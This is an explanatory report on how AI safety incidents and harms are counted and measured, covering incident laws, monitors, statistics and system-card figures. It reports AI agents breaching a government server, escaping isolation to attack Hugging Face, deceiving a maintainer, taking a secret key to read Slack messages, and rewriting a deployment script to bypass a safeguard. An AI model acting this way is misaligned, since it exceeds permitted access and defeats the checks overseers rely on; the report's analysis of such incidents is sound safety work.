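Laws that require developers to report incidents could standardise these choices. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to the most capable general-purpose models, among others. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

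| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control causing death or injury; certain deception of the developer | Same as California |
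| Deadline | "Without undue delay" for the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |

Both states also require developers to warn an authority within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A "catastrophic risk" means a risk that one event involving the model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

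The Medicare breach would probably not count under any of the three laws. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody stole a model. The agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government server, not OpenAI's monitoring. Even if European law applied, taking a statistics portal offline is not an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and there is no sign that the agent saw anyone's personal data. Services Australia rated the impact "low". Yet the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and set up a taskforce, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

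AISI's worst case would probably not count in California or New York either. The agent deceived a software maintainer rather than Anthropic, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

It is less clear whether the Hugging Face break-in belongs in the official total. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so they did get past their developer's controls. But lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, and whether this materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The official total may therefore leave out one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026.

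If the Medicare breach had been reportable, then counting from August 12, OpenAI would have had until August 27 under California's rule and August 15 under New York's, instead of waiting until September 10. New York's wording also makes it harder for a company to gain time by delaying a formal decision. But neither deadline would have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to find the breach.

A broader definition might have included more of these cases. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Medicare agent acted that way, but perhaps didn't demonstrably increase that risk. California has two definitions of "critical safety incident" in force. The one for whistleblowers, reproduced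 by FindLaw, also covers tampering with or theft of a model that leads only to property damage.

The public will see little of what developers report, because California and New York exempt the reports from public records laws. The states will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. California's first report could list no incidents even if everything described here had happened.

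### Counts built from the news

Public databases use much broader definitions, but they depend on news coverage. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database about an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and most of these reports are news articles. Editors decide whether each report concerns a new incident or one already in the database. The OECD's monitor uses software to find relevant news articles and group those about the same event.

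Grouping reports of the same event keeps a widely covered event from being counted a hundred times, but the databases still miss events that no newspaper covered. In terms of the formula, their count is the number of events multiplied by the chance that someone notices an event, a journalist hears about it, and an editor finds it interesting. Editors' interest changes with the news. If 1,000 similar events happen every year and the press covers 1% of them before a major scandal and 3% after it, a press-based count rises from 10 to 30.

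The Medicare breach happened in June, but the press didn't report it until September, so a database built from press reports couldn't have included it before then. A chart by date of publication would count it in September, among the other AI stories that followed the Hugging Face attack. A chart by date of occurrence would count it in June, but only after someone revised the June total.

These databases are still useful for finding out how systems fail. Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) compares the AI Incident Database with the records that aviation uses to avoid repeating accidents. An engineer designing an agent with internet access can learn a lot from one well-documented case, even if many similar ones are missing from the database.

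### Counts that improve on paper

A safety count can lose its meaning once companies are compared on it, as happened with self-driving cars. California required companies testing these cars to report each year how often the self-driving system disengaged because of a failure or because the human driver had to take over for safety. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or about one every 18,000 miles. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or about one every 13,000.

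Few specialists concluded that Baidu had the safer car. A company could improve its figure by driving on easier roads or by classifying fewer of its drivers' interventions as necessary for safety. It could also tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. These figures were already divided by miles driven, so adjusting a count for the amount of use doesn't by itself make it trustworthy.

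Social media companies' "proactive detection" rates leave out harmful content that the companies never removed. Facebook reported in 2021 that, of the hate speech it removed, its own systems had found about 97% before any user complained. That year, the Wall Street Journal published internal documents in which staff estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech.

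Both figures could be right, because the proactive rate leaves out everything the company never removed. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts and the company removes 4,000, including 3,880 that its software found before users reported them. The proactive rate is 97%, even though 96,000 hateful posts remain online.

Facebook also published a better measure, prevalence, which is the share of content views that involve hate speech. Its reviewers estimate this by labelling a sample of what people see, including material that no software flagged. In 2021 it was about 5 views in 10,000. Prevalence still depends on the company's definition of hate speech, but it doesn't fall just because the company puts less effort into finding hate speech.

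An AI developer that reported finding 97% of its known incidents itself would be making the same mistake. It could estimate the equivalent of prevalence by closely reviewing randomly chosen agent sessions, whether or not a monitor had flagged them. Rare events would require many reviews. If one task in 1,600 involves serious misbehaviour, reviewers would find only about six cases in 10,000 tasks. They could sample a larger share of suspicious sessions than of others and then adjust the estimate to account for this.

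### What to divide by

Ten incidents in a thousand conversations are much worse than ten in a billion, so a count needs a denominator. The number of conversations is usually a sensible one for a chatbot, but it works badly for agents, because a task may last two minutes or two days, and the longer task has many more chances to go wrong.

Counting incidents per agent hour accounts for the length of tasks, but it makes faster agents look worse. Suppose an old agent needs ten hours for a task and a new one needs five, and each takes a seriously unauthorised action once in 1,000 tasks. The old agent has one such incident per 10,000 hours and the new one has two, even though both would have the same number on the same work. Incidents per task is a better measure for comparing the agents, provided the tasks are similar.

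A third choice of denominator is the number of opportunities. An agent can only try to get round a restriction if it meets one, and many tasks contain none. Dividing its attempts by the number of times it was blocked therefore describes its behaviour better than dividing them by the total number of tasks.

The choice of denominator can change the result by a factor of a million. About 58% of the agents in the Hugging Face evaluation, or 700 agents, joined the attack. Those 700 are fewer than one in a million of the billions of runs in OpenAI's later review. The 58% figure is relevant to someone about to run a similar evaluation. The smaller figure is closer to what an average run would show, but it is reassuring only if the other runs offered similar temptations and OpenAI would have noticed misbehaviour in them.

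Rates from different monitoring systems are rarely comparable. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that an internal OpenAI monitor had checked tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions. In OpenAI's later replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about six serious flags per 10,000. The replay included only tasks in which the original model had used a tool, and the two systems may have used different thresholds for an alert, so the difference doesn't show that misbehaviour became six times as common.

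### Half as many flags for Astra

OpenAI avoided most of these problems within that replay. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same tasks and used the same monitor for both, so differences in workload can't explain why Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. If the flags are independent, the reduction is between about 30% and 69%.

The comparison still assumes that the monitor catches serious misbehaviour equally well in both models, although Astra's written reasoning reveals less. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models' true rates would be equal. A drop that large seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data, which leave traces outside the written reasoning, but OpenAI would need to publish detection rates for each model to rule it out.

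The serious flags cover behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. A security team can learn more from the following two examples than from the total. In one, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In the other, a safeguard blocked the deployment of unreviewed code, and Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception.

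In the replay, OpenAI also kept the earlier conversation unchanged and had each model produce only the final turn of each task. Such a test would mostly miss misbehaviour that builds up over many turns, as in AISI's exercise, or that involves a large group of agents working together.

*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally to judging a model's alignment (how well its aims match what its developers and users want) from data on everyday tasks. This is a good objection to the claim in OpenAI's summary that Astra is "better aligned", to the extent that the claim rests on this replay. It is weaker against the narrower use OpenAI recommends, anticipating problems when its own staff use Astra for coding.

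Even for that purpose, a lower rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. Sol received 2.15 times as many serious flags per task as Astra. If staff trusted Astra more and gave it 2.15 times as many tasks, the company would have about as many serious events as before.

### Counts as warnings

A count of incidents can justify action even when it is a poor estimate of the failure rate. Like a successful red-team attack, one confirmed case shows that a failure is possible, and further searching can only raise the count. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely its agents' behaviour is elsewhere, but that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", which is enough to warrant attention. Without waiting for a failure rate, it is now restricting internet access in its hacking exercises and building monitoring that can stop an agent while it is running.

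The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to search for others, which is how it found the Medicare breach. Investigators in aviation and medicine likewise value reports of near misses because they can use a known failure to decide where to look for others.

A low count is much weaker evidence. By March 2026, none of the tens of millions of coding sessions that Ellis describes had triggered OpenAI's highest alert level. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The count of zero may have been accurate for ordinary coding work, but the attack came from a cybersecurity evaluation.

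Treating every high count as a disgrace would also give companies a reason to monitor less. AISI found and published its own incident within about a week, whereas a testing organisation that never checked its logs would have had nothing to report. But a company whose systems are getting worse could easily claim that it found more incidents because it looked harder. To make that claim credible, the company should publish how much of its agents' activity it monitored in each period and how many planted cases its monitors caught.

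## Why are some harms easier to measure than others?

A program can count how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but nobody can run a biological attack to see whether a model's advice works. How much a safety figure can tell us depends partly on the harm, however carefully the developer runs the test. Five questions help to show how measurable a harm is:

1. Do people agree on what counts as the harm?
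2. Can someone observe whether it happened?
3. Is it common enough to appear in a sample of practical size?
4. Can testers get close to the conditions of real use?
5. Do law and ethics allow them to run the test?

If the answer to the second question is no, testers need a proxy, something easier to measure that should rise and fall with the real outcome. A harm can be hard to measure by all five questions and still be very serious.

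### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

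*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Anthropic tests its models on 300 election-related requests that break its rules. Claude Opus 5 handled all of them harmlessly, and its score of 100% is listed without a margin of error. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67% ± 0.66, which fits one failure in 300. The usual formula for a margin of error gives zero when there are no failures. But by the rule of three, Opus 5's true failure rate on such requests could be as high as 1%, so the test can't show which model is safer.

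To show that a harm occurs in no more than one in a million requests, a developer would need about three million trials in which it never occurred. Even a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms during those trials. At a rate of one in a million, a service with a billion requests a day would still produce about a thousand such harms daily.

Developers can run fewer trials by testing only the situations where the harm can occur. Suppose a failure happens only when a user is in a crisis, and one conversation in 10,000 involves a crisis. If a model passes 300 independent tests with users in crisis, its failure rate in such conversations is probably below 1%, and its overall rate is probably below one in a million. Showing the same thing with randomly chosen conversations would take about three million of them. But this holds only if the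 estimate of one in 10,000 is right, the test conversations resemble real ones, and the failure never happens outside a crisis.

The rule is also little help against attackers. Someone searching for the one request in a million that works isn't choosing requests at random.

### Cyber attacks

Cyber attacks are among the easiest harms to measure. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a model has to complete a 32-step attack that ends with stealing data from a protected database. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). A program can check which milestones a model has reached, so nobody has to judge whether a response was harmful. AISI can also repeat the attack as often as it likes without breaking into a real network.

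AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs and averaging 22 steps per run. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

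With only ten runs each, 3 and 6 successes could easily come from two equally capable models. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes real attacks difficult. It has no defensive software and no security staff responding to the intruder, and a model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. It also starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but isn't sure about well-defended ones. A later AISI report on open-weight models lists the same missing defences. Even AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, had no security team watching.

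A harm can also become harder to measure as models improve. AISI uses a separate set of shorter hacking tasks to estimate the longest task that models can complete reliably. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in the set on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the estimate. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

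### Biological weapons

The main biological risk is that a model helps someone make and release a dangerous pathogen. Testing this directly would be illegal and unethical, so developers use exams, written plans and harmless laboratory work as proxies.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. It also passed Anthropic's threshold for notable capability on two long planning tasks. But experts who tried the model in person disagreed about how helpful it was. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four.

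Anthropic also doubts one of its own proxies, an automated test of DNA design, and plans to drop it. The grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would have no biological effect.

A more direct approach is to test whether a chatbot helps people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. One group of 77 could use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the chatbots' safety classifiers off, while the other 76 participants had only the internet.

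The primary endpoint, the main result chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the chatbot group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the chatbots could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

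The trial was too small for such a difficult task. It was planned around expected success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. At the rate observed in the internet group, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the chatbots didn't help.

Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that chatbots made success on a "typical" task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The chatbot group also got further on average, which a yes-or-no measure of final success would not show. A larger share of people in that group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

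The trial ended in August 2025, so its estimates don't apply directly to newer models. The chatbots often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and later models may make fewer such mistakes. People may also have become better at using chatbots, since 40% of the chatbot group in the trial never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But a better model may not help someone with poor manual technique much. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

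Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that current models could do. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it doesn't show whether a novice could complete a whole project.

The trial still matters for interpreting exam scores, because leading models in 2025 already beat experts on some biology tests, yet novices who used them gained modestly at most. Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 therefore doesn't show how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help with known weapons, but calls this a conservative assumption because it can't say with full confidence whether the model can.

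### Manipulation

To reach Tier 2, Anthropic's higher threshold for harmful manipulation, a model must be able to run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their long-term beliefs without their noticing.

A simulation can test the first part fairly well. In the influence-campaign test described earlier, Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 run campaigns lasting several weeks on imitation social media sites, which banned accounts and limited how often the model could post. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive", partly because the model scored near the maximum. A harder simulation could leave room for higher scores, but only people's reactions can show whether a model wins their trust or changes their beliefs.

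Researchers can measure some kinds of persuasion in experiments with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

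Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

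That makes the AI more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain. The 95% interval for the fundraisers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and because the ratio divides by that effect, a small change in it can alter the result a lot. The gap of 14.7 pence between the AI and the fundraisers is better established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on new donations.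 The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up. A company could accurately report either 12.9 or 1.9 points for the same conversations, but only the second figure is evidence about lasting changes in belief.

The AI's advantage also depended on the length and speed of its messages. When the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did, it only tied with debaters they had coached. The full advantage might not carry over to a setting where an AI can't send long, fast replies.

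These experiments are much better evidence about human reactions than Anthropic's simulation, but they test a milder kind of influence. The researchers told the AI to persuade people with information, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. One scenario in Anthropic's simulation involved months of covert attempts to stop people voting, which an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve with real participants.

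Researchers can't measure whether a chatbot misled people just by asking them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Self-harm and mental health

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. A large company therefore has plenty of relevant conversations to study.

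Estimating the shares is still difficult. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change the figures substantially because such conversations are rare.

People also find it hard to agree on what a good response looks like. When OpenAI had clinicians review its models' answers in difficult conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If half the answers were acceptable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. On that assumption, the clinicians' Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.42 to 0.54.

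OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as desired 91% of the time, up from 77%, on the company's own automated test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The gain is large by OpenAI's definition of desired behaviour, but another group of clinicians might have arrived at different figures for both.

Later Anthropic figures show how much the type of test matters. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.30% of single requests that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer simulated conversations, it responded appropriately only 60% of the time, with a margin of 14 points. With the claude.ai system prompt, that rate was 94%. Mythos 5 had scored 54% without a system prompt, but with margins this wide, the six-point gain could be due to chance.

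A model may fail these tests without encouraging self-harm. Anthropic's reviewers objected when the model acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even when it also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. They also objected when it suggested less harmful substitutes, a practice clinicians disagree about. Some clinicians might have accepted these responses.

A developer usually can't see whether a user feels better, calls a helpline or comes to harm after the conversation ends. It would be indefensible to randomly assign people in crisis to a careful model or a careless one, even though researchers could learn more that way.

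### Child sexual abuse material

Sexual images of real children are among the most clearly defined harms here, although countries differ on drawings and other invented images. This harm is hard to measure mainly because making or possessing such images is a serious crime in most countries, often with no general exemption for safety testing. A tester who asks an image model for this material may commit an offence if its safeguards fail.

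Developers can measure whether a model refuses to generate child sexual abuse images, but they can't freely examine what it would produce if it didn't refuse. In November 2025 the British government proposed changing the law to let authorised developers and child protection organisations test whether models can generate these images. The change would remove part of the legal obstacle in Britain, but testers would still need protection from the psychological effects of the work.

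Claude produces only text, so Anthropic can test it more easily. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests about child safety sent without a system prompt, and appropriately in 84% of longer conversations. Anthropic says the model sometimes accepted an academic or protective explanation for a request and gave specific details about how abusers groom children. It argues that these details wouldn't meaningfully help an abuser because child-protection literature is equally detailed. Outsiders would need to read the responses to check that claim, and Anthropic has good reason not to publish them.

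### Bias and hate

Bias is easy to test at scale, but people disagree about what it is. In the BBQ bias benchmark, a model reads a text about two people, such as a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old, and has to answer which one was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown". Mythos 5.1 got 100% of the ambiguous questions right, and 89.9% of the questions where the text gave the answer.

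The model's errors on the second kind of question leaned slightly against stereotypes, because it was a little more likely to answer "unknown" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype than when it would have contradicted one. People who think fairness means treating groups alike would call this a small bias, but those mainly concerned with preventing models from spreading stereotypes might not mind it.

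Anthropic measures political bias with 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposing sides of an issue. A Claude model checks whether the answers engage with both sides in comparable depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. But some people would consider equal treatment a kind of bias when one side has much better evidence.

Countries define hate speech differently, and people within a country disagree about what counts as hateful. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) found that more conservative labellers were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A developer could therefore change its measured rate of hateful responses by hiring different labellers.

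### Do developers work on what they can measure?

If developers are judged mainly on published figures, they may neglect harms that are hard to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some much better than others. A bonus for the more measurable tasks can draw effort away from the rest. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. If the neglected work matters enough, a fixed salary can be better than a bonus.

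Rewarding people for improving a measure can draw effort away from harms it doesn't cover, even if the measure is valid, unlike most of the problems described by Goodhart's law. Suppose a company has ten safety engineers. Each can prevent five harms a year by improving the model's responses to single requests, or 20 by improving how it handles long conversations. If the company publishes only a score for single requests and rewards engineers for raising it, all ten may work on those. They would then prevent 50 harms a year instead of the 200 they could have prevented by working on long conversations, although the score would correctly show an improvement.

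The evidence that this happens in AI is indirect. Yu and colleagues describe the fixed prompts in most safety benchmarks as "optimized for ease of measurement". That supports the idea that convenience shapes how people build benchmarks, but it doesn't show how companies divide their safety work.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the tests that eight developers reported running on leading models from 2025. Five reported tests for cyber attacks, four for deception or related misbehaviour, and three for the ability to automate AI research. Ease of measurement alone doesn't explain these differences. Programs can check many AI research tasks as easily as hacking tasks, yet fewer developers reported testing them. Four developers also gave details of tests for biological or chemical risks, where the real outcome can't be observed. The severity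 of the harm and the developer's resources may have mattered more.

A better test of the theory would compare how much staff time and money companies spent addressing each harm before and after they began publishing a figure for it. Developers don't generally release that information, so the theory remains plausible but unproven for AI safety.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people, so that rewarding the first doesn't pull effort from the second. In AI, public bodies such as AISI can take on the hard-to-measure tasks because they have no product whose scores they need to improve. AISI did this when it took part in the persuasion experiments.

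This table applies the five questions to each harm. The answers are rough judgements.

| Harm | Agreed definition? | Observable outcome? | Common enough to sample? | Realistic conditions? | Free to test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Mostly | Yes, a program can check it | Yes, in simulations | Partly; active defenders are missing | Yes, on the tester's own network |
| Biological weapons | Mostly | No, only proxies | No | Partly, with harmless laboratory work | Only with harmless substitutes |
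| Manipulation | Partly | Short-term effects yes, lasting ones with difficulty | Yes, in experiments | Partly; participants have agreed to a study | Only for mild persuasion |
| Self-harm and mental health | Partly; clinicians disagree | The response yes, its effect on the user rarely | Yes, for large services | Partly, with simulated users | Not if it puts people at risk |
| Child sexual abuse material | Mostly, for images of real children | Yes in principle | Unclear | Rarely for images, partly for text | Very limited for images |
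| Bias and hate | No | The response yes, its wider effects rarely | Yes | Partly; many tests resemble quizzes | Mostly |

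## How can an outsider check a reported figure?

An outsider can catch some errors from the system card alone, and anyone with an ordinary account can repeat part of a test. Other checks require the model's responses or access inside the company.

### What a reader can establish from the document

For one test in its September card, Anthropic sent models 61 requests for things like malware and software for spying on people without their consent. The models were working in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and received each request ten times. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 5 83.6%, which looks like a clear improvement.

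Before accepting that, a reader should look for seven pieces of information.

| What to look for | What the card gives for this test |
|---|---|
| Numerator | Refusals of requests that break Anthropic's usage policy |
| Denominator | 61 prompts × 10 runs = 610 responses |
| Grader | Not stated |
| System version | The final model (labelled Mythos 5.1), with Claude Code's system prompt but without the extra safeguards customers may have |
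| Attempts | Ten runs per prompt, with no attacker adapting to the answers |
| Comparators | Opus 5 at 83.6%; Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 90.7% |
| Margin of error | None |

Comparison with the other models weakens the impression of progress. Fable 5.1 does better than Opus 5 but no better than the other two models, and Anthropic claims only that Fable 5.1 refuses at rates comparable to theirs. In a related test, in which models operate a computer, Fable 5.1 refused 85.71% of harmful tasks and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. These two figures aren't quite comparable, because the Opus 5 figure averages runs with and without thinking, while Fable 5.1 always had thinking on.

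A reader can also use simple arithmetic to check whether a reported rate is possible with the stated denominator. Psychologists use this check, called the GRIM test, to find averages that are impossible for the stated number of participants. The coding figures pass, since 551 refusals out of 610 give 90.3% and 510 give 83.6%. The computer-use test had 112 tasks, and Sonnet 5's rate was 84.68%. No whole number of refusals out of 112 gives that rate, and neither does the average of two such results, but 94 out of 111 does. One task may have dropped out, or Anthropic may have used a more complicated calculation than it describes. The effect on the rate is tiny, but a reader can find such discrepancies using only the published figures.

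### 610 responses or 61 prompts?

A reader can calculate the missing margin of error. For a rate *p* from *n* independent responses, the 95% margin is about:

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

With *p* = 0.903 and *n* = 610, this gives ±2.3 percentage points. But ten answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If the model always refuses some prompts and never refuses others, the nine repeat runs of each prompt add no information about how it handles malicious requests in general. In that case the effective sample size is 61, and the margin is ±7.4 points.

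The truth usually lies somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, and each prompt gets *m* runs, the first margin has to be multiplied by:

√[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the margin is ±5.5 points. This is called a clustered margin of error because the responses come in groups. It is the right margin for a reader who wants to know about other malicious requests, while ±2.3 points is wide enough for someone who cares only about these 61 prompts. Both margins assume that the prompts resemble a random sample of such requests, but test designers don't choose malware requests at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

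Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by 6.7 points. If all the responses were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be ±3.8 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. If we instead use the number of prompts as the sample size and treat the two models' results as unrelated, the margin is ±11.9 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Neither calculation uses the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are harder to recognise as malicious, and they are probably harder for both models. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty. For each prompt, we subtract Opus 5's refusal rate from Fable 5.1's, which gives 61 differences. If *s* is their standard deviation, the margin for the average difference is:

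1.96 × *s* ÷ √61

Fable 5.1 refused 41 more times than Opus 5 in total. The table shows three imaginary ways in which that could have happened.

| Where the 41 extra refusals came from | Average difference | Paired margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| 41 prompts each gained one refusal in ten runs | 6.7 points | ±1.2 |
| Four prompts went from no refusals to ten, and one gained a single refusal | 6.7 points | ±6.3 |
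| Nine prompts went from none to ten, five went from ten to none, and one gained a single refusal | 6.7 points | ±12.0 |

The first pattern would be strong evidence of a small, broad improvement. In the second, the result would depend entirely on five prompts, which might all be about the same kind of malware, and the formula isn't reliable with so few changes. The third pattern would be compatible with no improvement. Anthropic could show which pattern occurred by publishing 61 pairs of numbers, without revealing any prompts.

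Anthropic already knows about these methods, since one of its researchers, Evan Miller, recommended both clustered margins of error and paired comparisons in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

### Repeating the test

Someone with public access can write new prompts and send them to the model. The test should pair harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and task, such as a request to scan a hospital's network and a request to scan one's own. Without the harmless requests, the tester can't tell whether the model distinguishes between the two or refuses everything. The test should also word each request in several ways, because a model may react to alarming words instead of the request's aim.

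New prompts usually narrow the margin of error more than repeated runs do. Sending 610 different prompts once each gives the ±2.3-point margin, while sending 61 prompts ten times each could leave it at ±7.4 points, because repeated answers to the same prompt may be correlated. Repeats are useful for testing whether a persistent user would eventually get an answer. Different wordings of one request also form a cluster, so 200 requests in three wordings each don't count as 600 independent prompts.

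The outsider also has to test the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues say the settings that define it include the system prompt, the randomness of the model's word choice and the maximum answer length. An outsider can copy these if the developer publishes them, but often can't match the safeguards. Anthropic ran its malicious coding test without its additional safeguards. For security reasons, it now requires outside evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on, and ordinary customers can't switch them off either. An outsider who measured a 97% refusal rate on the same 61 prompts would therefore not have confirmed or refuted the 90.3%.

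Outsiders sometimes have no system to test, but they can still review the documents. Simula's review of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed only the documents, so Simula could publish it even though Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to comply with an emergency US export control order.

Testers also risk losing their accounts, because a researcher who asks a model for malware may look like a criminal to the company's abuse monitoring. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues called for a "safe harbour", a promise by developers not to suspend or sue people who do such research in good faith.

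### Regrading the answers

If the developer shares the responses, an outsider can check the grader without running the model again by having reviewers regrade a sample. The reviewers shouldn't see the original verdicts or which model wrote each response, because either could influence them. The sample should be stratified, with responses marked as failures and those marked as passes drawn separately, because if failures are rare, a simple random sample would contain almost only passes.

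Suppose a developer marks 400 of 10,000 responses as failures, a rate of 4%. Reviewers regrade 200 of those and 200 of the 9,600 passes. They agree that 150 of the first group are failures, which is 75%, and find four more failures among the passes, which is 2%. Their estimate of the total is:

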